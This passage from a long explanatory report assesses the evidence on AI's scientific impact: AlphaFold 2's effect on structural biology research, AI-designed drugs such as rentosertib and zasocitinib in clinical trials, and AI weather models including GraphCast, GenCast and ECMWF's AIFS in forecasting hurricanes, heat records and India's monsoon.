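| Distinct proteins covered | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Proteins with no earlier structure | 48.8% | 44.3% |

Users' total number of publications rose much less, by 2.5 percent for researchers and 5.1 percent for laboratories.

Researchers who adopted AlphaFold 2 may have been the kind who would have deposited more structures anyway. To test for this, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson looked at people who had adopted other new methods in structural biology. If good researchers adopt anything new, these people should also have deposited more structures, but mostly they did not. This is reasonable evidence that a general taste for novelty doesn't explain the result, but it doesn't exclude a narrower kind of selection. An AlphaFold 2 prediction helps experimenters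 finish a structure, so people who are about to solve one have a particular reason to use it. The paper in which they first cite AlphaFold 2 may be the one that reports the new structure, in which case the adoption and the extra output are the same event. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot rule out unobserved differences, and even after matching, the laboratories that used AlphaFold 2 had the stronger record of depositing structures.

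Hill and Stein counted the protein structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 instead of comparing AlphaFold 2 users with non-users. Excluding near-duplicates and Covid proteins left 61,638 structures. The rate of deposits hardly changed after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021. Experimenters weren't just finishing old projects, because more than 60 percent of the latest deposits used data collected after the release.

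Crystallographers had changed how they worked. They can interpret their X-ray data more easily if they start from a similar structure, but before 2021 that usually meant the solved structure of a related protein. They were about 40 percentage points less likely to use this method on proteins without such a relative. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, and when crystallographers used the method on these proteins, more than half of the starting models they reported came from AlphaFold.

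Selection can explain how AlphaFold 2 users pulled ahead of non-users while the total number of structures stayed flat. Suppose 100 laboratories normally deposit 10 structures a year each, or 1,000 in all. One year, 20 of them have promising projects, adopt AlphaFold 2 to help with them, and deposit 13.3 structures each. The other 80 are between projects and deposit 9.2 each. Users deposit 45 percent more than non-users, but the total is still about 1,000, and the 20 laboratories might have deposited more that year even without AlphaFold 2.

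A real gain among users could also be too small to notice in the total. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 come from papers that cite AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold 2 had increased the number of these structures by 45 percent, from about 14 to 20.5 for every 100 deposited that year, the total for the field would have risen by only about 7 percent. A rise that small could easily go unnoticed in Hill and Stein's quarterly counts. The two studies are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with anything close to a 45 percent increase across structural biology.

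### Which proteins do scientists study now?

Experimenters may be choosing different structures to solve, even if they solve about as many as before. Hill and Stein found little sign of this overall, since the average confidence of AlphaFold 2's predictions for the proteins that experimenters chose fell by only about one point. Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) looked within narrow classes of protein and, according to Hill and Stein's summary, found that experimenters moved away from proteins that AlphaFold 2 already predicts very well, especially where few other scientists needed the structure.

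Mohnen and Gans reached a nearly opposite result. They estimate that deposits rose by 41 percent for proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts confidently along their whole length, compared with those it can't predict confidently at all. The increase came from further work on proteins that already had a structure, often to capture another shape or a bound molecule, while the number of first structures did not rise. They worry that future models will have less varied data to learn from. Sun and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that the share of experimental work on novel proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped declining after AlphaFold 2's release.

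These studies probably disagree in part because they define novelty differently and make different comparisons. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another, so a shift of effort between proteins would produce their 41 percent even if the total number of structures stayed the same. Whether AlphaFold 2 has made experimental work more adventurous is still unsettled.

The evidence is better for biologists who use protein structures but don't solve them. Hill and Stein took 546,646 well-catalogued proteins, of which 8 percent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2, and counted the research papers about each, excluding those that solved structures. Research on the proteins that had lacked an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the rest, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. For example, a laboratory studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish had found a protein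 on the egg that was essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for an obscure sperm protein, Tmem81, suggested an answer, which the team confirmed by experiment.

These percentages measure a shift in attention, not an increase in total publications. In Hill and Stein's data, papers about already solved proteins fell by 39 percent after 2021 and papers about the others fell by 29 percent, probably because the database's curators take years to add recent work. Only about 2 percent of the papers had cited AlphaFold 2 by 2024. Hill and Stein suspect that many users don't cite it, and they found that the citation rate was about 50 percent higher in papers on the newly revealed proteins. The higher rate supports their explanation, but the low overall rate leaves some room for other causes.

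Hill and Stein found no comparable shift in early drug research. They estimated a 2 percent increase in the number of published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 34 percent, so they could have missed a gain as large as the one in basic research. Their count also excludes the many tests that companies keep secret.

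Still, there are good reasons why drug research might lag. A protein's shape is of limited use to a drug company until someone has shown what the protein does in a disease. Poor predictions may not be the main obstacle, since Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery but only if we can trust it* reports a study in which AlphaFold 2's structures guided a computer search for drug candidates as well as experimental structures did for the two proteins tested. Consistent with the weak-link models, Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up.

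### What would have happened without AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 left all competitors far behind at CASP14, according to the course notes *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era*. But in July 2021, the same month that DeepMind released the AlphaFold 2 code, Minkyung Baek, Baker and colleagues published RoseTTAFold, a free program whose accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's. If RoseTTAFold is the system researchers would have used instead, AlphaFold 2 added some accuracy and a very convenient database, and its lead lasted well under a year.

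That comparison understates DeepMind's contribution. Baker's team built RoseTTAFold after seeing DeepMind's presentation at CASP14, and borrowed ideas from it. Without AlphaFold 2, they would have had neither those ideas nor the proof that such accuracy was possible. Experts were shocked by the result, which suggests they had not expected to reach it soon. But Baker's laboratory and others were already applying neural networks to evolutionary data, and scores had begun to climb by 2018. A delay of a few years seems more likely to me than one of a few months or of decades, but nobody has measured it.

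Before AlphaFold 2, biologists could already build rough models of many proteins at almost no cost by using the solved structure of a close relative as a template. Hill and Stein report that about 40 percent of the proteins in their catalogue had such a relative. When they counted proteins with even a loosely similar solved relative as already solved, the estimated increase in basic research fell to between 7 and 17 percent. AlphaFold 2 made the most difference for proteins with no useful template.

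All of these programs depended on the PDB. Since the early 1970s, experimenters have deposited about 130,000 unique structures there, which at $100,000 each would cost $13 billion to replace. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure to publish it. Without the archive, DeepMind would have had almost nothing to train on, although it might have managed with a smaller one. OpenFold's developers found that their version of AlphaFold 2 stayed surprisingly accurate when they cut the size and variety of its training data. Few other sciences have such a large collection of problems with reliable answers, so AlphaFold 2's success may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

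AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold are narrow systems, and ESM3 is a scientific foundation model. Structure prediction has reached the third grade of evidence, routine use, but nobody has yet measured a benefit to patients. Protein design is less advanced. RFdiffusion meets the second grade because outside laboratories have used it to make working proteins, while the evidence for ESM3's fluorescent protein comes from the model's own developers.

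## AI-designed medicines in clinical trials

Knowing a protein's shape helps with one early step of drug development. Developers first choose a *target*, usually a protein they think drives a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks or activates the target, and alter it until it is potent, lasts long enough in the body and seems safe. After animal tests, developers test it in people in three phases of trials. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, says in Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* that the whole process often takes more than 10 years and costs more than $2 billion.

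The trial figures in this table come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Stage | Typical length | Share that move on | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | – | Ranking targets, generating and screening molecules |
| Animal and safety tests | 1 to 2 years | – | Predicting toxicity |
| Phase 1: 20 to 100 people, safety and dose | Several months | About 70% | Few |
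| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients, first signs of benefit | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Predicting outcomes, planning the trial |
| Phase 3: 300 to 3,000 patients, proof of benefit | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% | Predicting outcomes, planning the trial |
| Regulator's review | 6 to 12 months | – | Few |

Multiplying the three shares gives 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275, or about 0.06, so roughly 6 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

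### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico, is the most thorough test of AI drug design so far, because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. About 5 million people have the disease, and they survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account by PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the drug's trial. Older drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

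Insilico used a different program for each step, according to its *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). It chose the target using PandaOmics, which was trained on biological data on patients with lung fibrosis and on text such as scientific papers and trial results. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a review, adds that the researchers filtered the program's suggestions for novel proteins that a small molecule could plausibly block, then picked an enzyme called TNIK from the resulting short list.

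A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, these were meant to form hydrogen bonds with one amino acid in the enzyme and fill a deep pocket nearby with a water-repelling group. Chemists still had to make the candidates, test them in cells and animals, and refine them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from target to chosen molecule took about 18 months. It also reports a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

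*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, a small early form of phase 2. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. Depending on the dose, between 72 and 83 percent of patients on the drug had an adverse event, compared with 71 percent on placebo. The most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea. The trial attracted attention for its effect on *forced vital capacity*, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

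The gap is about 119 millilitres, but the groups were very small. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a 95 percent range from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres, so chance could explain the gap. Other small trials have produced similar results. GRI-0621, a drug with no such link to AI, beat placebo by 99 millilitres in a 12-week trial of 35 patients, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Oral therapy GRI-0621 boosts lung function, repairs tissue in IPF*. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes rentosertib's effect on quality of life as "largely inconclusive".

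A phase 3 trial should settle whether rentosertib works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial's first patient in September 2026. The trial will give 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres either rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and AIAIAI.FYI lists main results for October 2029. The trial's lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If that is right, AI's counterfactual contribution could be large, since no rival was about to test the same idea. But nerandomilast, a conventional drug, has already slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase 3 trial, so rentosertib is not patients' only hope.

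### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to pharmacies. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps to drive inflammation. The evidence that it works is strong. In two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants, Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, compared the pill with a placebo and with apremilast, an older drug. These were the results after 16 weeks:

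| Share of patients | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 69–71% | 30–32% | 11–13% |
| At least 90% improvement | 52–61% | 16–17% | 4–5% |

In a later trial against Sotyktu, a TYK2 drug that Bristol Myers Squibb sells, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin. That was over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA is reviewing zasocitinib under its faster priority procedure and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. Europe's regulator is also reviewing it.

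BioSpace's headline credits AI more than the drug's inventors do. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning together with physics simulations that use the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind. Its head of research told PharmaVoice, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for the compound, which Nimbus identified in 2020. The drug also acts on a target that was already known.

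Zasocitinib also has good substitutes. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that up to 55 percent of patients taking Johnson & Johnson's pill Icotyde, which the FDA has already approved, had a 90 percent improvement by week 16. Comparing separate trials is unreliable, but zasocitinib clearly adds much less benefit for patients than a comparison with placebo suggests.

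### Antibiotics

Neural networks contributed more directly to the discovery of several antibiotic candidates. In 2020, James Collins, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT measured how well 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a network to predict this from a compound's structure. They ran it on about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates and tested 99 of its best predictions, and 51 of them inhibited the bacterium. One was halicin, a former diabetes drug candidate whose structure is unlike that of ordinary antibiotics. It cured mice of infections with resistant bacteria. In 2023, Stokes, Collins and others used the same approach to find abaucin, which works mainly against the hospital pathogen *Acinetobacter baumannii*.

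Those networks chose from existing compounds. In 2025, Collins's group used generative models to propose more than 36 million possible compounds, most of them new. In one branch of the project, the team asked commercial chemists about 80 promising designs, but the chemists could make only two. Of the 24 new compounds the team tested in all, seven killed the intended bacteria. The best two, NG1 and DN1, reduced infections in mice with gonorrhoea and with MRSA, a drug-resistant staphylococcus.

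The evidence for all four antibiotics comes from laboratory dishes and mice. Even a successful trial might not bring one into wide use, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to prevent resistance. This leaves companies with few sales. The biotechnology company Achaogen went bankrupt in 2019, less than a year after the FDA approved its new antibiotic.

### Has any regulator approved an AI medicine?

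The FDA had not fully approved any medicine that AI discovered or designed when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its list in November 2026. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reported that September that China's regulator had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a Covid-19 pill that Westlake University and its partners developed with help from AI.

Like the HIV drugs of the 1990s, Mprosevir blocks a protease that the virus needs to copy itself. The team began with a *DNA-encoded library*, a mixture of 49 billion compounds, each with a DNA tag. They exposed the protease to the mixture and used the tags to identify more than 100 compounds that seemed to bind. They then used an AI model built for this protease to choose nine of them for the chemists to make, and six were strongly active. The team spent two more years improving the compounds, retraining the model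 on data from each round of experiments.

The library therefore cut 49 billion compounds to about 100, and AI saved the chemists from making roughly 90 more. That helped, but it can hardly explain by itself why the drug went from discovery to the end of its trials in three and a half years. Covid trials are quick because patients recover or worsen within weeks. In 刘 (2026), *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, a Chinese news report, Huang Jing, a Westlake professor who worked on the drug, says that AI has cut costs but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole. Paxlovid, which blocks the same protease, was already on sale, so Mprosevir probably adds little to what patients already had.

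An earlier approval counts if AI only has to suggest a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI used a computer-searchable map of biomedical knowledge to propose baricitinib, an arthritis pill, for Covid. It later reduced deaths in large randomised trials, and the FDA approved this use in 2022. General language models now make similar suggestions.

### Success rates

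Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group made the best-known count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs, covering trials up to the end of 2023. They found that 21 of 24 drugs (88 percent) succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2.

These samples are too small to show that AI drugs do better than others. Success in 21 out of 24 cases is consistent with a true success rate of about 68 to 97 percent, which just includes the FDA's 70 percent. For phase 2 the range is 12 to 74 percent, and one fewer success would have put AI drugs below the FDA's 33 percent.

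The samples are also selected, because companies decide which drugs to call AI-discovered, and people use the label loosely, as they do with zasocitinib. Many of these drugs act on targets that other drugs had already proved safe to block, which should raise the success rate regardless of how the molecule was designed. Passing phase 1 can also reflect a company's finances, since a young firm with one product has strong reasons to continue. AI may well help in phase 1, because designers can screen out molecules with obvious toxicity. But most drugs fail in phase 2, often because the target matters less in patients than in mice, and a better-fitting molecule can't fix that. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 failed in phase 2 in 2023.

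Nobody can calculate a meaningful rate for phase 3 yet. Candidates now in phase 3 include rentosertib and GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised using AI. Results from GB-0895's two trials are due in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, the company with the closest links to AlphaFold, has not reported giving a drug to a patient. Google DeepMind spun it out in 2021 to design medicines, with Demis Hassabis as its chief executive. Hassabis first expected trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment on 17 November 2026, it reported positive results from laboratory and animal work and said its first trials were still to come. Six days later, it added a cancer partnership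 with the drug company MSD (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*) to its earlier deals with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson.

Isomorphic's own drugs are for cancer and immune diseases. Its design system, IsoDDE, combines specialised models that predict how a molecule will fit its target and how tightly it will bind. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in one test of molecules bound to proteins, but nobody outside the company has replicated this. The delay shows that predicting structures well was not enough to get a drug into trials quickly, but a year is short in drug development, so it doesn't show that the designs are poor.

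### Why the path is still long

Insilico says in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that it now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a molecule, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. The comparison is loose because Insilico may choose easier projects. The baseline also differs between sources. Khaleej Times' *UAE develops first AI-discovered drug candidate in less than 12 months* (2026), on another Insilico drug, says that finding the compound alone can traditionally take more than four years.

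Even if the saving is real, it is a small share of rentosertib's total development time. Insilico began looking for a target around 2019, chose the molecule in early 2021 and started phase 3 in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after that if all goes well, for a total of about eleven years. If getting from target search to chosen molecule had taken 2.5 to 4 years instead of 18 months, the total would have been 12 to 13.5 years, so AI has shortened the path by roughly 8 to 19 percent.

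Some people in the AI industry think trials could shrink too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect would need less testing. Statistics partly support him. A common rule for the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the typical variation between patients. A drug with d = 0.25 needs about 256 patients per group, while one twice as effective needs only 64.

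Zasocitinib shows the limits of this argument. Its effect was so large that about ten patients per group would usually have been enough to show that it beat a placebo, yet Takeda's application draws on nearly 3,000 patients. Regulators also want to know about rare harms and the effects of months of use. If a drug seriously injures 1 person in 1,000, a trial has to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

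AI could also reduce the number of patients on placebo. The company Unlearn trains models on records of past patients to predict how each participant would have done without the drug, and Europe's regulator endorsed a version of the method in 2022. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the real outcomes, a trial needs about a quarter fewer patients. At that correlation, rentosertib's phase 3 trial would need 240 patients instead of 320, which would speed up recruitment, but each patient would still take the pills for a year.

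Drug companies could gain more by avoiding failures. At the success rates the FDA reports, about 16 drugs must enter phase 1 for one to get through phase 3. If better targets doubled the success rate in phase 2, eight would be enough, even if trials took just as long. Insilico has a program, inClinico, for predicting trial outcomes, and Isomorphic plans to spend some of its new funding on AI for clinical development. Neither company has yet shown that its approach makes trials shorter or more successful.

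Narrow systems did most of the AI work on these medicines, although PandaOmics also learned from scientific text. In medicine, the fourth grade of evidence, measured benefit to people, comes before the third, routine use, because regulators want proof of benefit first. Zasocitinib has reached the fourth grade, but AI deserves only part of the credit. AI contributed much more to rentosertib, which has shown only early signs of benefit. The antibiotics have yet to show any benefit in people.

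## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, while new drugs take years to test, so there is much more evidence on how well AI works in forecasting. AI also had to improve on stronger existing methods, because meteorologists already had physical models that could forecast most weather several days ahead.

### How a physical forecast works

A conventional forecast has two stages. In the first, called *data assimilation*, a program estimates the current state of the whole atmosphere. Satellites, balloons and weather stations leave large gaps, so the program starts from its own previous forecast and adjusts it to fit the new measurements. Suppose the previous forecast gives 12°C for some town, a thermometer there reads 14°C, and the program gives the reading twice as much weight as the forecast. The new estimate is (12 + 2 × 14) / 3, or about 13.3°C.

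In the second stage, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and uses the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions in each cell will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the end of the forecast.

Researchers usually compare AI models with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that HRES, the centre's best-known single forecast, took about an hour to cover ten days. More computing power makes such a model more accurate, but more records of past weather help only if experts study them and improve the equations, which is slow.

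### How a learned model works

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learns to forecast directly from past weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then treats its prediction as the current state and predicts the next six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. A state consists of 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, for each of about a million points on the globe.

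DeepMind trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a modern physical model. It first trained GraphCast to predict single six-hour steps, then runs of up to 12 steps, because errors too small to matter after six hours can build up over three days. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips, a tiny run by the standards of general models. Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, works in a similar way but has separate models for steps of different lengths, so it can forecast a week in seven 24-hour steps.

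Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, up to ten days ahead. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3 percent of them, and most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, far above the weather people notice. For the large-scale pressure pattern, its errors were about 7 to 14 percent smaller. It produced each forecast in under a minute on one chip.

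GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which blurs its longer-range forecasts and makes them a poor guide to storms and heatwaves. Suppose a cold front is equally likely to reach a city or miss it, leaving the temperature at 20°C or 30°C. A forecast of 30°C has a squared error of 0 half of the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50. A forecast of 25°C always has a squared error of 25, so the model will forecast 25°C even though neither outcome produces that temperature. Blurring explains little of GraphCast's lead, since GraphCast was still more accurate in 88 percent of the comparisons after Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by the best amount for each.

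### Forecasts with probabilities

Forecasters deal with uncertainty by producing an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each show one way the weather could develop. If 15 of 50 forecasts show a storm hitting a city, the chance of that happening is about 30 percent. The forecasts in ECMWF's physical ensemble differ mainly because each starts from a slightly different estimate of the current weather.

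GenCast, another DeepMind model, uses diffusion, the method behind AlphaFold 3, to turn random noise into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise leads to a different future. DeepMind's later model FGN, also known as WeatherNext 2, instead combines four separately trained networks and makes small random changes inside each one. DeepMind trained it to minimise the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which for an ensemble is

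CRPS = (average distance from a member to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two members)

In the cold front example, an ensemble with half its members at 20°C and half at 30°C scores 5 − ½ × 5 = 2.5, whichever of the two temperatures occurs. A single forecast of 25°C scores 5. Lower scores are better, so this training rewards a model for showing both possibilities.

FourCastNet 3, from the chip company Nvidia, is also trained with this score. According to Stanford HAI, it produces a 60-day global forecast in under 4 minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. The speed lets forecasters run far larger ensembles, but it is not evidence that the forecast for day 60 is accurate.

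### AI at the weather services

ECMWF began running its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physical model in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures and about a thousandfold cut in energy use per forecast. A later issue of its newsletter gave a more typical figure of 5 to 15 percent fewer errors for forecasts several days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10 percent, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. ECMWF added an ensemble version in July 2025.

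The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced three AI systems that December. It made the first, AIGFS, by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. AIGFS produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3 percent of the computing that NOAA's physical model uses, although TechSpot notes that NOAA's energy comparison leaves out training. In early results, the second system, an ensemble, made useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its physical counterpart. The third system combines the AI and physical ensembles. It consistently beat both in NOAA's first tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), so the physical forecasts still contain information that the AI ones lack.

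### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center started using AI models in June 2025. Over that year's Atlantic season, DeepMind's ensemble beat every other computer model on both the paths and the strength of storms, according to an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, reported in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025). In University of Miami researcher Brian McNoldy's preliminary figures for 13 storms, the ensemble's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for NOAA's physical model. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) points out that this comparison left out ECMWF's model, traditionally the stronger rival.

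In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), from French research institutes and the insurer AXA, measured how much probability each ensemble gave to a storm's actual location. FGN did better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms from 2025, and GenCast did better for 78 percent. On an earlier set of 106 storms, FourCastNet 3 did better than the physical ensemble 58 percent of the time.

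In October 2026, conventional models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle as a Category 2 hurricane, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The National Hurricane Center had kept its forecasts close to DeepMind's and had predicted Category 2 from its first advisory, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Although one storm is limited evidence, this case shows that forecasters now rely on AI when models disagree.

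The models predict cyclone strength less well. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast put strong winds in the right places but underestimated the peak, while the physical ensemble came closer. This seems to conflict with Franklin's result. A likely explanation is that the study took peak winds from the models' global weather maps. The models were trained to produce those maps partly from ERA5, which understates cyclone winds. DeepMind also trained its cyclone forecasts on 45 years of storm records, which give the storms' true strength.

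The AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physical models overall from 2020 to 2024, but worse than they did for the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

### Record-breaking weather

A model that learns from the past may fail when weather is more extreme than any in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests this on every case in 2020 where the weather at a grid point broke that month's record from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for many of them. On these cases, HRES was more accurate than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI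 model, FuXi, at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the old record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that the comparison was unfair. All three AI models learned to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is seldom a record, whereas HRES is a single run of a physical model and can show an extreme. The researchers compared ensembles instead, using temperatures over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction for its past errors, because weather services rarely publish raw output. They scored forecasts of records with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast probability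 and what happened (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not).

| Improvement on the raw physical ensemble, three days ahead | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | Corrected physical ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures (CRPS) | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| Heat records (Brier score) | 24% | 21% | 14% |

Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the raw physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

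These results depend partly on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ECMWF's operational estimates, on which the developers had fine-tuned both AI models. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost much of their lead and did worse than the physical ensemble on some forecasts of record temperatures. In a more neutral test against readings from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 beat the physical ensemble on records by 10 percent at three days and 19 percent at three and a half days.

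Their objection is strong, and for heat the best AI ensembles now seem at least as good as the physical ensemble. But the objection doesn't obviously explain all of the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases where the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record, and HRES was still more accurate. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, so the findings on cold and wind still hold for the models that Zhang's team tested.

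### Dependence on physical models

Most AI weather models depend on physical models, which produce both the ERA5 data they are trained on and the starting states for their daily forecasts. AIFS also uses a coarser grid than ECMWF's physical ensemble (31 km versus 9 km). The Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium considers the physical ensemble indispensable for fine detail.

AI models also learn the quirks of their training data. Wessel and colleagues found that a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physical ensemble when scored against ERA5, but came last when scored against ECMWF's operational estimates.

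Aardvark Weather forecasts directly from raw observations, without a physical model to prepare the starting state, which shows that AI can replace physical models in daily forecasting. Such a system might still not have been possible without them, because its developers trained it on ERA5, a dataset produced with a physical model.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

The clearest attempt to use these models to help poor people took place in India in 2025. Farmers who plant at the first rain can lose their crop if a dry spell follows, so they need to know when continuous rain will begin. The agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of when it would begin to 38 million farmers in 13 states.

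*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts that combine AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which joins a physical model to neural networks, with a statistical model built on 124 years of rain-gauge data. The statistical model accounts for whether the rains have already started, which farmers know. In one region, past dates alone give a 9 percent chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they haven't started by 26 June, the chance is 42 percent.

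That simple model is a strong alternative, and beyond one week the AI models alone couldn't reliably beat it. The combined forecasts did, by about 15 percent on the Brier score at one week ahead and by less at longer range. In 2025 the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, and the combined forecasts predicted the pause. They scored about 20 percent better than past dates alone, partly because past dates were an unusually bad guide that year. The programme also started too late for seven of the areas it covered, where the rains had begun before the first forecast went out.

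It is less clear whether the farmers gained, as no published study yet appears to have measured how the 2025 forecasts affected crops or incomes. In earlier randomised experiments, farmers changed what they planted and how much they invested after receiving forecasts. Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who helped design the 2025 forecasts, estimates that such forecasts bring farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends, according to *India Just Proved A Better Way to Build AgriTech Solutions* (Vota, 2026).

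Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast should be judged by whether farmers change their decisions, not by one season's harvest, because a farmer who buys drought-resistant seed after a warning may harvest less if the drought never comes, even though the protection was worth having. Checking for changed decisions is a sensible way to test whether a forecast is useful, provided farmers understand the forecast, but it can't show how large the benefit is.

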